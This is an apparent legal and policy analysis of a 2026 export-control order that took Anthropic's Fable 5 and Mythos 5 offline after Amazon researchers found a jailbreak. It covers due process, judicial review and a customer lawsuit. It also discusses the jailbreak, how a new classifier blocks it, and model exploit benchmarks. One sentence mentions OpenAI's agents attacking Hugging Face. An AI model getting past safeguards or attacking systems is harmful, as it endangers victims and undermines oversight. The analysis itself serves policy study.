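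The drawback of a request is that it needs no legal basis, published reasons or end date. OpenAI's protest suggests that it did not feel entirely free to refuse, and it had just watched the government take Anthropic's best models offline. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it wrote to distributors about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors withdrew the books, and the Court treated the letters as censorship. To use that precedent, OpenAI would have to show that officials had threatened it, and there is no public evidence that they did.

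Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz have proposed the JAWBONE Act to curb indirect government censorship of speech, including on AI systems. It is unclear whether the bill would cover a request to delay a model because of its hacking abilities.

Customers have even less basis for a challenge than the developer does. Because Lutnick had signed a letter, Legion LegalTech could sue over Fable 5, and members of Congress could ask him about the regulation he had cited. A business waiting for GPT-5.6 could complain only about OpenAI's own decision to delay it.

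## What notice and hearing does a company deserve?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Officials must usually tell the owner what they plan to do and hold some kind of hearing before they act. In a real emergency, they may act first if a prompt hearing follows. Because the rule covers only procedure, an order can violate it even when the danger was real. If a court treated the June 12 order as a license for speech, the stricter *Freedman* safeguards would also apply.

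### Acting first and holding the hearing later

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry so that they could destroy it as unfit to eat. The company refused, saying that the poultry was sound and would keep for another three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could destroy bad food without a hearing, and that legislators had wide discretion over whether to require one.

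The Court allowed this because the owner could sue the inspectors afterward, and they would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food was bad. Anthropic had no comparable remedy. Federal law shields officials from most such suits, and the government has not agreed to pay damages for discretionary policy decisions. Even if Anthropic had proved that Fable 5 was safe, it probably could not have recovered its losses.

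The inspectors had also closed the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods, until the company gave up the poultry. The company's lawyers did not press the point, but the Court remarked that this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Lutnick's order was narrower, since Anthropic could still sell its other models. But it also covered Mythos 5, although officials were complaining about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

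In a more modern example, Congress in 1977 let federal inspectors stop a coal mine at once if it put the public in imminent danger. A trial judge in Virginia ruled this power unconstitutional after finding that inspectors had issued three such orders against one company, at significant cost to it, and that the agency had overturned them on appeal. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981), reasoning that the successful appeals showed that the review process worked.

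Two features of the mining law persuaded the Court. First, the law defined the danger that allowed inspectors to act as one a rational person would not expose himself to during the time needed to fix it. Second, it gave mine owners a quick way to object. The Interior Department had five days to answer a request for temporary relief and had to hold a public hearing at or near the mine within 30 days, as a federal court in Tennessee explained in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980). The Virginia judge had wanted an answer within 24 hours, but the Supreme Court saw no evidence that the department could work that fast.

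The June 12 order had neither feature. Its standard, "unacceptable risk", is much looser than the one for mines. That alone might not invalidate the order, because the Court has accepted loose standards before. For example, it upheld a statute that let regulators take over a savings and loan association whose managers were "unsafe or unfit". But the owners in those cases could count on a hearing afterward.

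### Did Anthropic lose any property?

The government could argue that Anthropic lost nothing the Constitution protects. In 1904 the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and on that view permission to export is a privilege that officials can withdraw. This argument would be strong against a company that wanted to ship chips to China, but it is weaker against Anthropic because Anthropic also lost sales to Americans under contracts it had already signed.

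The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 it bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that military aircraft used for bombing practice. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, decided the deal threatened national security, and the president ordered Ralls to sell. The government said Ralls had bought the companies knowing this might happen. The court held that Ralls owned them under state law once the deal closed, and the president could not take them away without due process.

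### Applying *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Courts decide how much procedure the government must provide, and when, using the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits because officials decided he had recovered. The rules required officials to send people in his position a questionnaire and a summary of the evidence, and to let them respond in writing, before stopping payments. The Court held that this was enough, even though an oral hearing and a final decision could take more than a year. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed.

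The test weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, which includes the burden of more procedure. It also accounts for the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much a better procedure would reduce that risk.

Anthropic had a large interest at stake. It lost sales of its two best models, and customers had reason to wonder whether to build on the next one. Eldridge would have received back pay if he had won, but Anthropic would not have been repaid for its lost sales. The Court also said that it matters how long a wrongful loss might last, and the June 12 order had no end date. But Anthropic still had other products and plenty of money. At the time of *Mathews*, the Court had required something close to a trial beforehand in only one case, which concerned welfare recipients who might have had nothing to live on. Anthropic therefore had a good claim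 to some procedure before the order but a poor claim to a full hearing.

The risk of a mistake was high. Eldridge's case depended on written reports by doctors who had examined him, and his representative could read them. Anthropic says the government gave it only a verbal description of the evidence. Officials had known about Amazon's finding for about a day. The main dispute was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

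A few hours of testing might have largely settled that. Engineers from both sides could have given the same code to GPT-5.5 and the other public models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Both sides already knew the subject, because the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours in total. A short conversation about the draft letter could also have narrowed its scope, for example by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

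Several more days might have added less. Anthropic's engineers met CAISI's researchers on June 15, and the controls stayed in place. By then the officials were defending a decision they had already made, so an earlier meeting might have gone differently. But the outcome suggests that the two sides disagreed partly about how much risk to accept, which testing can't resolve.

National security is about as strong an interest as the government can have, and courts accept that officials sometimes need to move fast. But giving Anthropic a written summary and a few hours to answer it would have been a small burden. In seizure cases, officials often avoid giving notice because the owner might hide the property. Anthropic had no reason to hide Fable 5, and officials had already told it what they wanted. One official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according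 to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). That helps the government show that it gave some warning, but also makes it harder for the government to argue that it had no time to put the evidence in writing.

The government could also cite *Mathews*, where the Court gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith view that their own procedures were fair, and judged procedures by how well they work in most cases rather than in rare ones. Most is-informed letters restrict particular sales, and a mistake in one doesn't take a product away from the whole American public. Anthropic could answer that a court should not judge an order of this size by letters about individual shipments.

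The test probably allowed Lutnick to act that Friday without a formal hearing. His conduct afterward is much harder to reconcile with the test, because he gave Anthropic no written account of the evidence and no date for a hearing.

### A narrow jailbreak and an attack in progress

Whether officials should delay a shutdown to hear from the company depends heavily on what they know about the danger. Suppose a wrongful shutdown would cost $200 million, and one more day of discussion would cut the chance of a mistake from 30% to 20%. The extra day would then save an expected $20 million. Waiting makes sense if the expected harm from leaving the model on that day is less than $20 million.

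| | Chance of a serious attack that day | Damage from an attack | Expected harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak that few people know about | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Attack in progress | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |

These numbers are invented, and judges do not decide cases with such a table. But the table shows why the same company could deserve a day's notice in one case and none in the other. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in July, nobody would have expected officials to hold a hearing before stopping them. Evidence of an attack is also easier to check than a forecast, so a hearing would correct fewer mistakes.

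The June 12 order falls between these cases. Neither side has reported that anyone used Amazon's technique in an attack, but other people might have found it too. The mining law's definition is useful here because it depends on whether the harm is likely to happen before the owner can fix the problem. The repair to Fable 5 took about two weeks, which was too long to leave the jailbreak unfixed if it gave attackers powerful new abilities, but fixing it prevented very little if it only reproduced what GPT-5.5 could do.

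### When the evidence is secret

The government may say it cannot share its evidence without revealing how it collects intelligence. Courts have dealt with this problem mostly in cases about groups that the State Department lists as foreign terrorist organizations. Banks can freeze a listed group's money, and anyone who knowingly supports the group commits a crime.

The D.C. Circuit (2001) considered the listing of an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, and its political arm. It held that the secretary of state must tell a group that a listing is coming, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The secretary can show classified evidence only to the judges, and can delay the notice until after the listing if he shows a particular need.

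The government argued that mistakes were unlikely because the secretary had to consult the attorney general and the treasury secretary first, and notify congressional leaders. The court did not think this could replace notice to the group itself. The same reasoning applies to the June 12 order. Officials say they consulted the NSA, but that gave Anthropic no chance to answer.

The State Department repeated its mistake a few years later. In July 2008 the People's Mojahedin asked to come off the list, saying it had renounced violence. Officials met its representatives and received their evidence, but showed them the unclassified part of the government's file only after refusing the request. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the meeting was not enough, because the group could not respond to material it had not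 seen. This precedent is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that the June 12 phone calls gave Anthropic its hearing.

*Ralls* extended these protections to an ordinary business. The court said that Ralls should have received notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president acted. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon in September, wrote the opinion. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted at the time that the government typically shared none of its reasons, even unclassified ones, with the companies it investigated. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but as Lawfare explained, the judges held that a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

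| What the D.C. Circuit requires | What Anthropic had before the letter | What it had afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the action | Phone calls on the same day | The letter, with instructions for seeking a license |
| The unclassified evidence | A verbal account from officials and Amazon's own warning | Technical meetings from June 15, but no published findings |
| A chance to rebut it before the decision | Calls about withdrawing Fable 5 | Two weeks of private talks while the models were offline |

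Anthropic was better off than the People's Mojahedin in that it had already seen Amazon's report, so a court might call the lack of a written explanation harmless. But Anthropic did not have the military intelligence finding that Lutnick cited, and it could not have learned from Amazon's report why officials thought Russian or Chinese officers would get the models.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, went further in 2012, when it ruled that the Treasury had to give an Oregon charity its reasons for freezing the charity's assets. The Treasury also had to do what it could to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance read the file. Either would have been practical in Anthropic's case, since the company had been sharing sensitive test results with the government for nearly two years.

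Winning such a case may not change much. The Oregon charity remained on the Treasury's list because the court thought better procedure would have made no difference. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit left the People's Mojahedin on the State Department's list while the department reconsidered, and the department confirmed the listing that September. After the second ruling, in 2010, the department took so long that the court gave it four months to decide. The department removed the group in September 2012. If Anthropic had won on the same ground, a judge might have ordered officials to give the company a summary of their evidence while the models stayed offline.

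### What customers and employees can claim

Customers lost access to models they had paid for, but they probably had no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided to stop paying for care at a Philadelphia nursing home that did not meet its standards. Residents argued that they should have a hearing first because moving could harm their health. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. It compared them to a defendant's family, who may suffer badly if he goes to prison but have no right to take part in his case.

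The Court took a similar view of contracts in 1923. During the First World War, the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer with a contract to buy some of it at a good price sought compensation. The Court refused, holding that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A business with a prepaid subscription to Fable 5 would face the same objection.

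There are practical reasons for this rule. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and no agency could hear them all before acting in an emergency. The company also usually has the money and the motive to challenge a bad order on its customers' behalf. That second reason applied poorly in June, when Anthropic chose to negotiate in private. That may have been sensible for the company, but its customers had no say in the terms, which included a new classifier that made Fable 5 less useful for some of them.

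A customer could try to distinguish *O'Bannon* by citing the unnamed official's account that Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown. But the residents in *O'Bannon* lost even though the government knew they would have to move.

The order named foreign nationals, so they have a somewhat better argument that it was aimed at them. Those living in the United States have due process rights. Those abroad usually have none unless they have substantial connections with the country, though in 2001 the D.C. Circuit found such connections for a group with an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. Anthropic's foreign engineers clearly have due process rights. But a hearing exists to settle disputed facts about a person, and the order depended only on their citizenship and immigration status, which most of them would not dispute.

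### Applications and appeals inside BIS

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a license. Under the EAR, BIS has 90 days, not counting some delays, to decide an application or refer it to the president. The same limit applied to encryption in the 1990s. If BIS intends to refuse, it must explain why in writing, as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. This explanation and chance to respond are close to what the D.C. Circuit requires, but they come months after the restriction starts. Lutnick's regulation also sets a presumption of refusal. An application for a named engineer would have been straightforward to write, but one for millions of users whose nationality Anthropic did not know would have been nearly impossible.

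The company can also try to appeal, though it is unclear whether the appeal rules cover a letter from the commerce secretary himself. The rules are open to anyone "directly and adversely" affected by a BIS action, a phrase that probably excludes customers. An appellant has 45 days to ask the under secretary who runs the bureau to reconsider. The under secretary must decide within a "reasonable time", and the restriction stays in force meanwhile unless he suspends it. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have been reviewing an order signed by his own superior. He later defended that order before Congress.

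Finally, the company can ask the department to withdraw the letter. The EAR set no procedure or deadline for this, but a foreign company on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a license for American goods, has a published procedure for requesting removal. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access and how soon, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

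Anthropic's informal talks produced an answer in 18 days, faster than either formal route was likely to. But officials could have let the talks run on for months. Coal companies have more leverage because the law gives the Interior Department a deadline. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), a federal court in Virginia held that once the department missed its five-day deadline, the company no longer had to pursue its remedies within the agency. A company under an is-informed letter has no such deadline to cite when it tells a judge that it has waited long enough.

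## Can a court review such an order?

A court can review an order like the June 12 one, but Congress has ruled out most of the grounds on which challengers usually win. A challenger must show that the order violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress granted. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June 12 order but dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again.

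### What the exemption takes away

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people ask a court to set aside a decision that has harmed them. ECRA exempts export controls: "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" the APA's main sections, which cover public comment on new rules, formal hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), *Administrative procedure*, 2024).

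The Export Administration Act of 1979 also had this exemption from judicial review, and the National Academies described it as the only major export control statute that did. After the act lapsed in 1994, challengers could at least argue that the exemption had lapsed with it. ECRA restored the exemption in 2018.

The most important loss is review for arbitrariness. Under the APA, a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In practice, the agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and had a sensible reason for its decision. A judge applying that test could have asked why a British engineer at Anthropic needed a license, or why a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards justified withdrawing Mythos 5.

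Challengers also lose automatic access to the agency's file. In an APA case, the government normally has to give the court the record on which officials acted. Judge Lin had such a record in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and called it "slim" in her opinion. Someone suing over the June 12 order would have to persuade a judge to make the government produce whatever CAISI and the NSA had told Lutnick.

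ECRA makes an exception for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering a formal hearing. To get that hearing, Anthropic would have had to keep serving foreign nationals, wait for BIS to charge it, and risk criminal prosecution.

### Constitutional claims

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA technician had told a security officer that he was gay. He said he had never given secrets to a partner, and a polygraph test indicated that he was telling the truth. The agency still decided that he was a security threat, refused to explain why, and dismissed him. A statute let the director dismiss employees whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable" for the country. The Supreme Court held that this left judges no standard to apply under the APA, because they could hardly test the decision without cross-examining the director about national security.

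But the Court let the technician pursue his constitutional claims. It would not assume that Congress meant to bar such claims unless Congress had made that especially clear. The government warned that these suits would mean "rummaging around" in the CIA's affairs. The Court replied that judges already heard discrimination claims against the CIA and could limit what the agency had to disclose.

ECRA excludes only sections of the APA, so it does not bar constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that the order violated its rights to free speech and due process, or that it was retaliatory. Each claim has difficulties, but none would have required a judge to decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

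### Orders that go beyond the statute

A challenger can raise that question without the APA only through ultra vires review, a court's power to stop an official who acts outside the law. This power is older than the APA, but courts now use it sparingly. In the leading modern case, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), a labor board put professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers without letting the professionals vote on it. The statute expressly forbade that, so the Supreme Court allowed the suit.

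The Court restated the limits of ultra vires review in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel at a private site in West Texas. The state and a local business argued that the commission had no authority to license storage away from a reactor. By six votes to three, the Court refused to decide whether they were right. It said that ultra vires review is available only when an agency acts wholly outside the powers Congress gave it and breaks a "specific prohibition" in a statute. In the Court's view, the challengers had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. The Court added that such claims rarely succeed, repeating an older comparison to a Hail Mary pass in football.

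The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the trial court where Legion sued, has applied this approach to ECRA. After paying $500,000 to settle charges that it helped ship aircraft parts to restricted recipients, FedEx challenged BIS's view that a carrier can be liable for such shipments without knowing they are illegal. FedEx argued that because Congress had excluded only APA suits, a court should simply ask whether BIS had read the statute correctly. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused because doing so would have restored the kind of suit Congress had prohibited. A challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

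Eleven days later the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, accusing it of using forced labor, which the company denied. Under ECRA, the department must list foreign threats under a policy that mentions weapons and terrorism but not human rights. Judge Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, held that the department could list the mill anyway. He relied on a clause that allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits it.

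Katsas also rejected an argument similar to one that critics of the June 12 order have made. The company pointed to a bill that would have added human rights to the policy, and said Congress would not need it if the department already had the power. Katsas answered that a bill can settle a disputed point, and that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command. The Remote Access Security Act would therefore give little help to a challenger.

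The table applies these rulings to the main statutory objections to the order.

| Objection | Source of the limit | Difficulty under ultra vires review |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model is not an export. | ECRA's definition of "export" and BIS's rules | The definition says what an export "includes", so a court may find no specific prohibition. |
| Officials skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies. | § 4817 of ECRA | The command is fairly clear, but it affects only one of Lutnick's two grounds. |
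| Claude's answers are informational materials. | § 4817, which borrows IEEPA's exceptions | The prohibition is express, but it may not cover new answers, and it too affects only one ground. |
| The military intelligence regulation cannot support a worldwide rule. | § 744.22 of the EAR | Katsas doubted that a breach of an agency's own regulation counts at all. |

The government could lose on § 4817 and still keep the order in force under the military intelligence regulation. The challenger's best reply is that ECRA gives the department power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. If a chat with Fable 5 is none of these, the order was outside the act, and no catch-all clause can save it. That may well be the better reading of ECRA, but Texas made the same kind of argument about nuclear licenses and lost.

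Lawyers disagree about how much *NRC v. Texas* changed. Farah's *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (2025) cites at least two legal experts who thought the ruling could narrow ultra vires review. But Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* argues that it broke no new ground, and that courts remain more willing to hear constitutional claims and challenges to the president's own actions. A US official said Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, but Lutnick signed the letter and cited his department's powers, so a court would probably treat the order as the department's.

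### How far judges defer

Judges usually defer to officials about whether a threat exists. The government's preferred precedent for this deference is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost a laborer's job at a naval facility because the Navy denied him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the denial. The Court added that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security affairs, unless Congress has provided otherwise. Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, that officials and lower courts have read too much into this remark. The case was about what Congress intended, and the president's freedom to act still depends on what Congress has enacted.

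In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, accepting the government's security reasons despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims. Before that ban, though, several agencies had reviewed conditions around the world, and Trump's proclamation explained the findings country by country. Lutnick offered no findings, so even a judge inclined to defer to the government would have had little basis for doing so.

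Courts are less deferential about what statutes mean. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, they used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. It also said that an agency's long-standing and consistent interpretations can be especially useful. That favors BIS's old opinions on cloud computing over a new theory in a private letter. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) considers the loss of deference worrying for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" to respond to changing threats.

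But *Loper Bright* may not help much in a case under ECRA, because the Court based it on the section of the APA that tells judges to decide "all relevant questions of law", and ECRA excludes that section. In the FedEx and Changji cases, the D.C. Circuit also gave extra deference to the department's reading of a national security statute. It relied on older foreign affairs cases, so that deference may still apply now that *Chevron* is overruled. But in the tariff case of February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the president's reading of IEEPA even though he had declared an emergency over foreign threats. Even a judge who read ECRA without any deference might conclude that Lutnick was wrong, but not so obviously wrong that the order was ultra vires.

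### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models. On June 23, eleven days after Lutnick's letter, it sued in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

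According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. Business Today (2026) reported Legion's complaint that each day of the order "sidelines its engineers, and erodes the company's ability to survive". Legion had a legal reason to use such strong language, because courts seldom treat lost revenue alone as irreparable harm but may do so when the losses threaten a company's existence. The government could have answered that Legion still had Anthropic's older models and models from Anthropic's competitors.

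MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. In the ECRA claim, the most important of the three, Legion argued that giving someone access to a hosted model does not release the model's technology. The Harvard Law Review agreed that the government's probable position did not easily follow from the statute. Without the APA, though, Legion would have had to meet the ultra vires standard.

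Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, so the claim under that statute was probably a way to raise the argument about informational materials.

The APA claim was the least likely to succeed. Legion could have argued that an order that ECRA does not authorize is not a function "exercised under" it, so the statute's APA exemption does not apply. FedEx had made this argument, but only in a footnote. The D.C. Circuit said that it merely repackaged the ultra vires claim, and that FedEx had also forfeited it by not raising it outside the footnote.

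The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. There is no known ruling on any of its claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) gives Legion's side. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", and without evidence or process. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the terms Lutnick set on June 30 is not neutral.

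### Could a customer sue at all?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Legion had a good claim to standing because it said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and it lost that use. Standing is separate from due process. Customers may have no right to a hearing before the government acts, but they can still ask a court whether the action was legal.

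The Supreme Court accepts an indirect injury when the government's action predictably leads someone else to cause it, so Legion could have answered an objection that Anthropic was the one that switched the model off. In 2025, for example, the Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules that applied to carmakers. Anthropic's reaction to a threat of criminal penalties was just as predictable. Legion could also show that striking down the order could help, since Anthropic would then have good reason to restore Fable 5.

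Even if Legion had won, the court might have allowed Anthropic to serve only Legion, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that judges generally may not block a government policy for people outside the case. The Court left open whether judges can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but ECRA excludes that remedy too. Anthropic could have won broader relief because the order was addressed to it.

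### When the government withdraws the order

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case normally ends as moot when the plaintiff has nothing left to gain from it. Under the voluntary cessation rule, withdrawing an order does not always end the case, because officials could otherwise impose an order, withdraw it when somebody sued, and then impose it again.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned while traveling in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. He said FBI agents offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case. An official later declared that the government would not relist him based on "currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this declaration was not enough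 to end the case. The government had to show that its conduct could not "reasonably be expected to recur", and it had not said what it would do if Fikre acted the same way again.

Legion would have had a strong argument under *Fikre*. On June 30 Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement, which gave less assurance than Fikre received. The government would have replied that Fable 5 now had a better classifier, so the same facts were unlikely to arise again. Two justices wrote separately in *Fikre* that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot.

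Legion could have tried another exception, for disputes that are "capable of repetition" but always end before a court can decide them. The Supreme Court has treated two years as short enough to qualify, so 18 days easily would. Legion would also have had to show that it could reasonably expect to face the same kind of order again. It dropped the case before any judge ruled on these arguments. By then it had its model back, and continuing would have meant paying for a long lawsuit over a principle.

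### Eighteen days and the speed of courts

A temporary restraining order is the fastest remedy. It freezes the situation, often for 14 days, until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. For a preliminary injunction, the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favor relief. The table lists the June 12 controls alongside the time courts took in other cases.

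| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The June 12 controls, from start to finish | 18 days |
| Harvard's restraining order over its foreign students in May 2025 | Hours after it sued |
| Anthropic's preliminary injunction against the Pentagon | 17 days after it sued |
| Final judgment for Anthropic in the same trial court | Over five months after it sued |
| The appeal in the Changji case | Over eight months after the trial court refused an injunction |
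| The appeal ruling in the FedEx case | About three years after it sued |

Anthropic filed its Pentagon suit on March 9, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), and won the injunction on March 26. If it had sued over the June 12 order on Monday, June 15, and the court had worked at the same speed, it would have had a ruling on July 2, the day after Fable 5 came back.

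A restraining order could have come much sooner, but a judge would have had to decide within days whether to put back online a model that officials called dangerous. The government could have shown the judge classified evidence in private, and few judges would have wanted to risk restoring the model in case the government was right. Harvard's case was easier in this respect, because letting its students stay for another two weeks posed no comparable risk.

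Courts would be more useful against a shutdown that lasted for months. Officials who expect a judge to eventually examine an order also have a reason to keep proper records from the first day.

### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so it was plainly willing to sue the administration, but it did not join Legion's suit. The Next Web reported that, when asked about the case, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

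The company has not explained its choice, but several possible reasons follow from the law. In the Pentagon case it could bring an APA claim, and it had public attacks by Trump and Hegseth as evidence of retaliation. It would have had neither against Lutnick. A judge could have declared the order illegal, but the company needed to negotiate to have CAISI and the NSA tell customers and other officials that they accepted the new safeguards. Even if the company had won in court, Lutnick could have sent a second letter with better reasons.

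Anthropic will also need the department's goodwill when it releases its next model. BIS has this kind of leverage over most companies it regulates. FedEx settled with the bureau twice, and both times it gave up its right to contest the settlement in court. Lutnick's power to restore the controls gives Anthropic a similar reason to stay out of court, although the three commitments he listed on June 30 did not include a promise not to sue.

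Private deals with the government seriously weaken judicial review as a check on emergency orders. The company with the best claim has the most to gain from such a deal, which leaves its customers with little to sue over. It also means no court rules on the legal theory behind the order, so officials can use it again against a developer with less money and political influence.

Legion's lawsuit may still have had some influence, but the timing alone is weak evidence of it. Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 three days after Legion sued and lifted the rest four days later. But Anthropic and the government had been talking since at least June 15, and officials tied both decisions to progress on safeguards.

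## Did switching off the models reduce the danger?

A shutdown makes people safer only if it takes away something that attackers cannot get elsewhere, keeps it away long enough to matter, and costs less than the harm it prevents. A rough formula shows how these conditions combine:

net benefit = (attacks per day using the model) × (extra damage per attack compared with the next best tool) × (days offline) − (cost of the shutdown)

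If attackers can do the same damage with another model, the extra damage is zero, and the shutdown has only drawbacks, however long it lasts. The formula leaves out any repairs the company makes during the shutdown, which may keep preventing harm after the model returns.

### What other models could do

After the order, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the report's one piece of exploit code. Anthropic named eight of these models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

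Lutnick's order did not cover Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and he had no power over Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, on June 13 anyone could have repeated the Amazon researchers' work with another Anthropic product. The extra damage in the formula would then have been close to zero for the technique that prompted the order.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. It gave no success rates, and a model that finds a flaw once in twenty tries is much less useful than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for, so it cannot show what their technique would have produced against harder targets. Still, CyberScoop wrote that "by all accounts" the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge, and Moussouris, who had read the report, took a similar view.

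CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards concerns how hard it is to get past the classifiers, so it does not settle whether switching off the models reduced the danger. Anthropic does not claim that CAISI checked the company's comparison with other models.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are too vague to help an attacker. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer. The classifier therefore helps mainly if the technique could also have given users access to abilities that only Fable 5 had. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. These continued after the shutdown ended, and Anthropic has given no figure for them.

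### The government's case

Officials worried about future jailbreaks as well as this one. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced them that people would soon get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the dangerous abilities they block. Anthropic agrees that those abilities exist. It describes Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

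A test in July found the best American models well ahead of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, in cyberattack ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI ran the test shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One set of tasks required models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Overall, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

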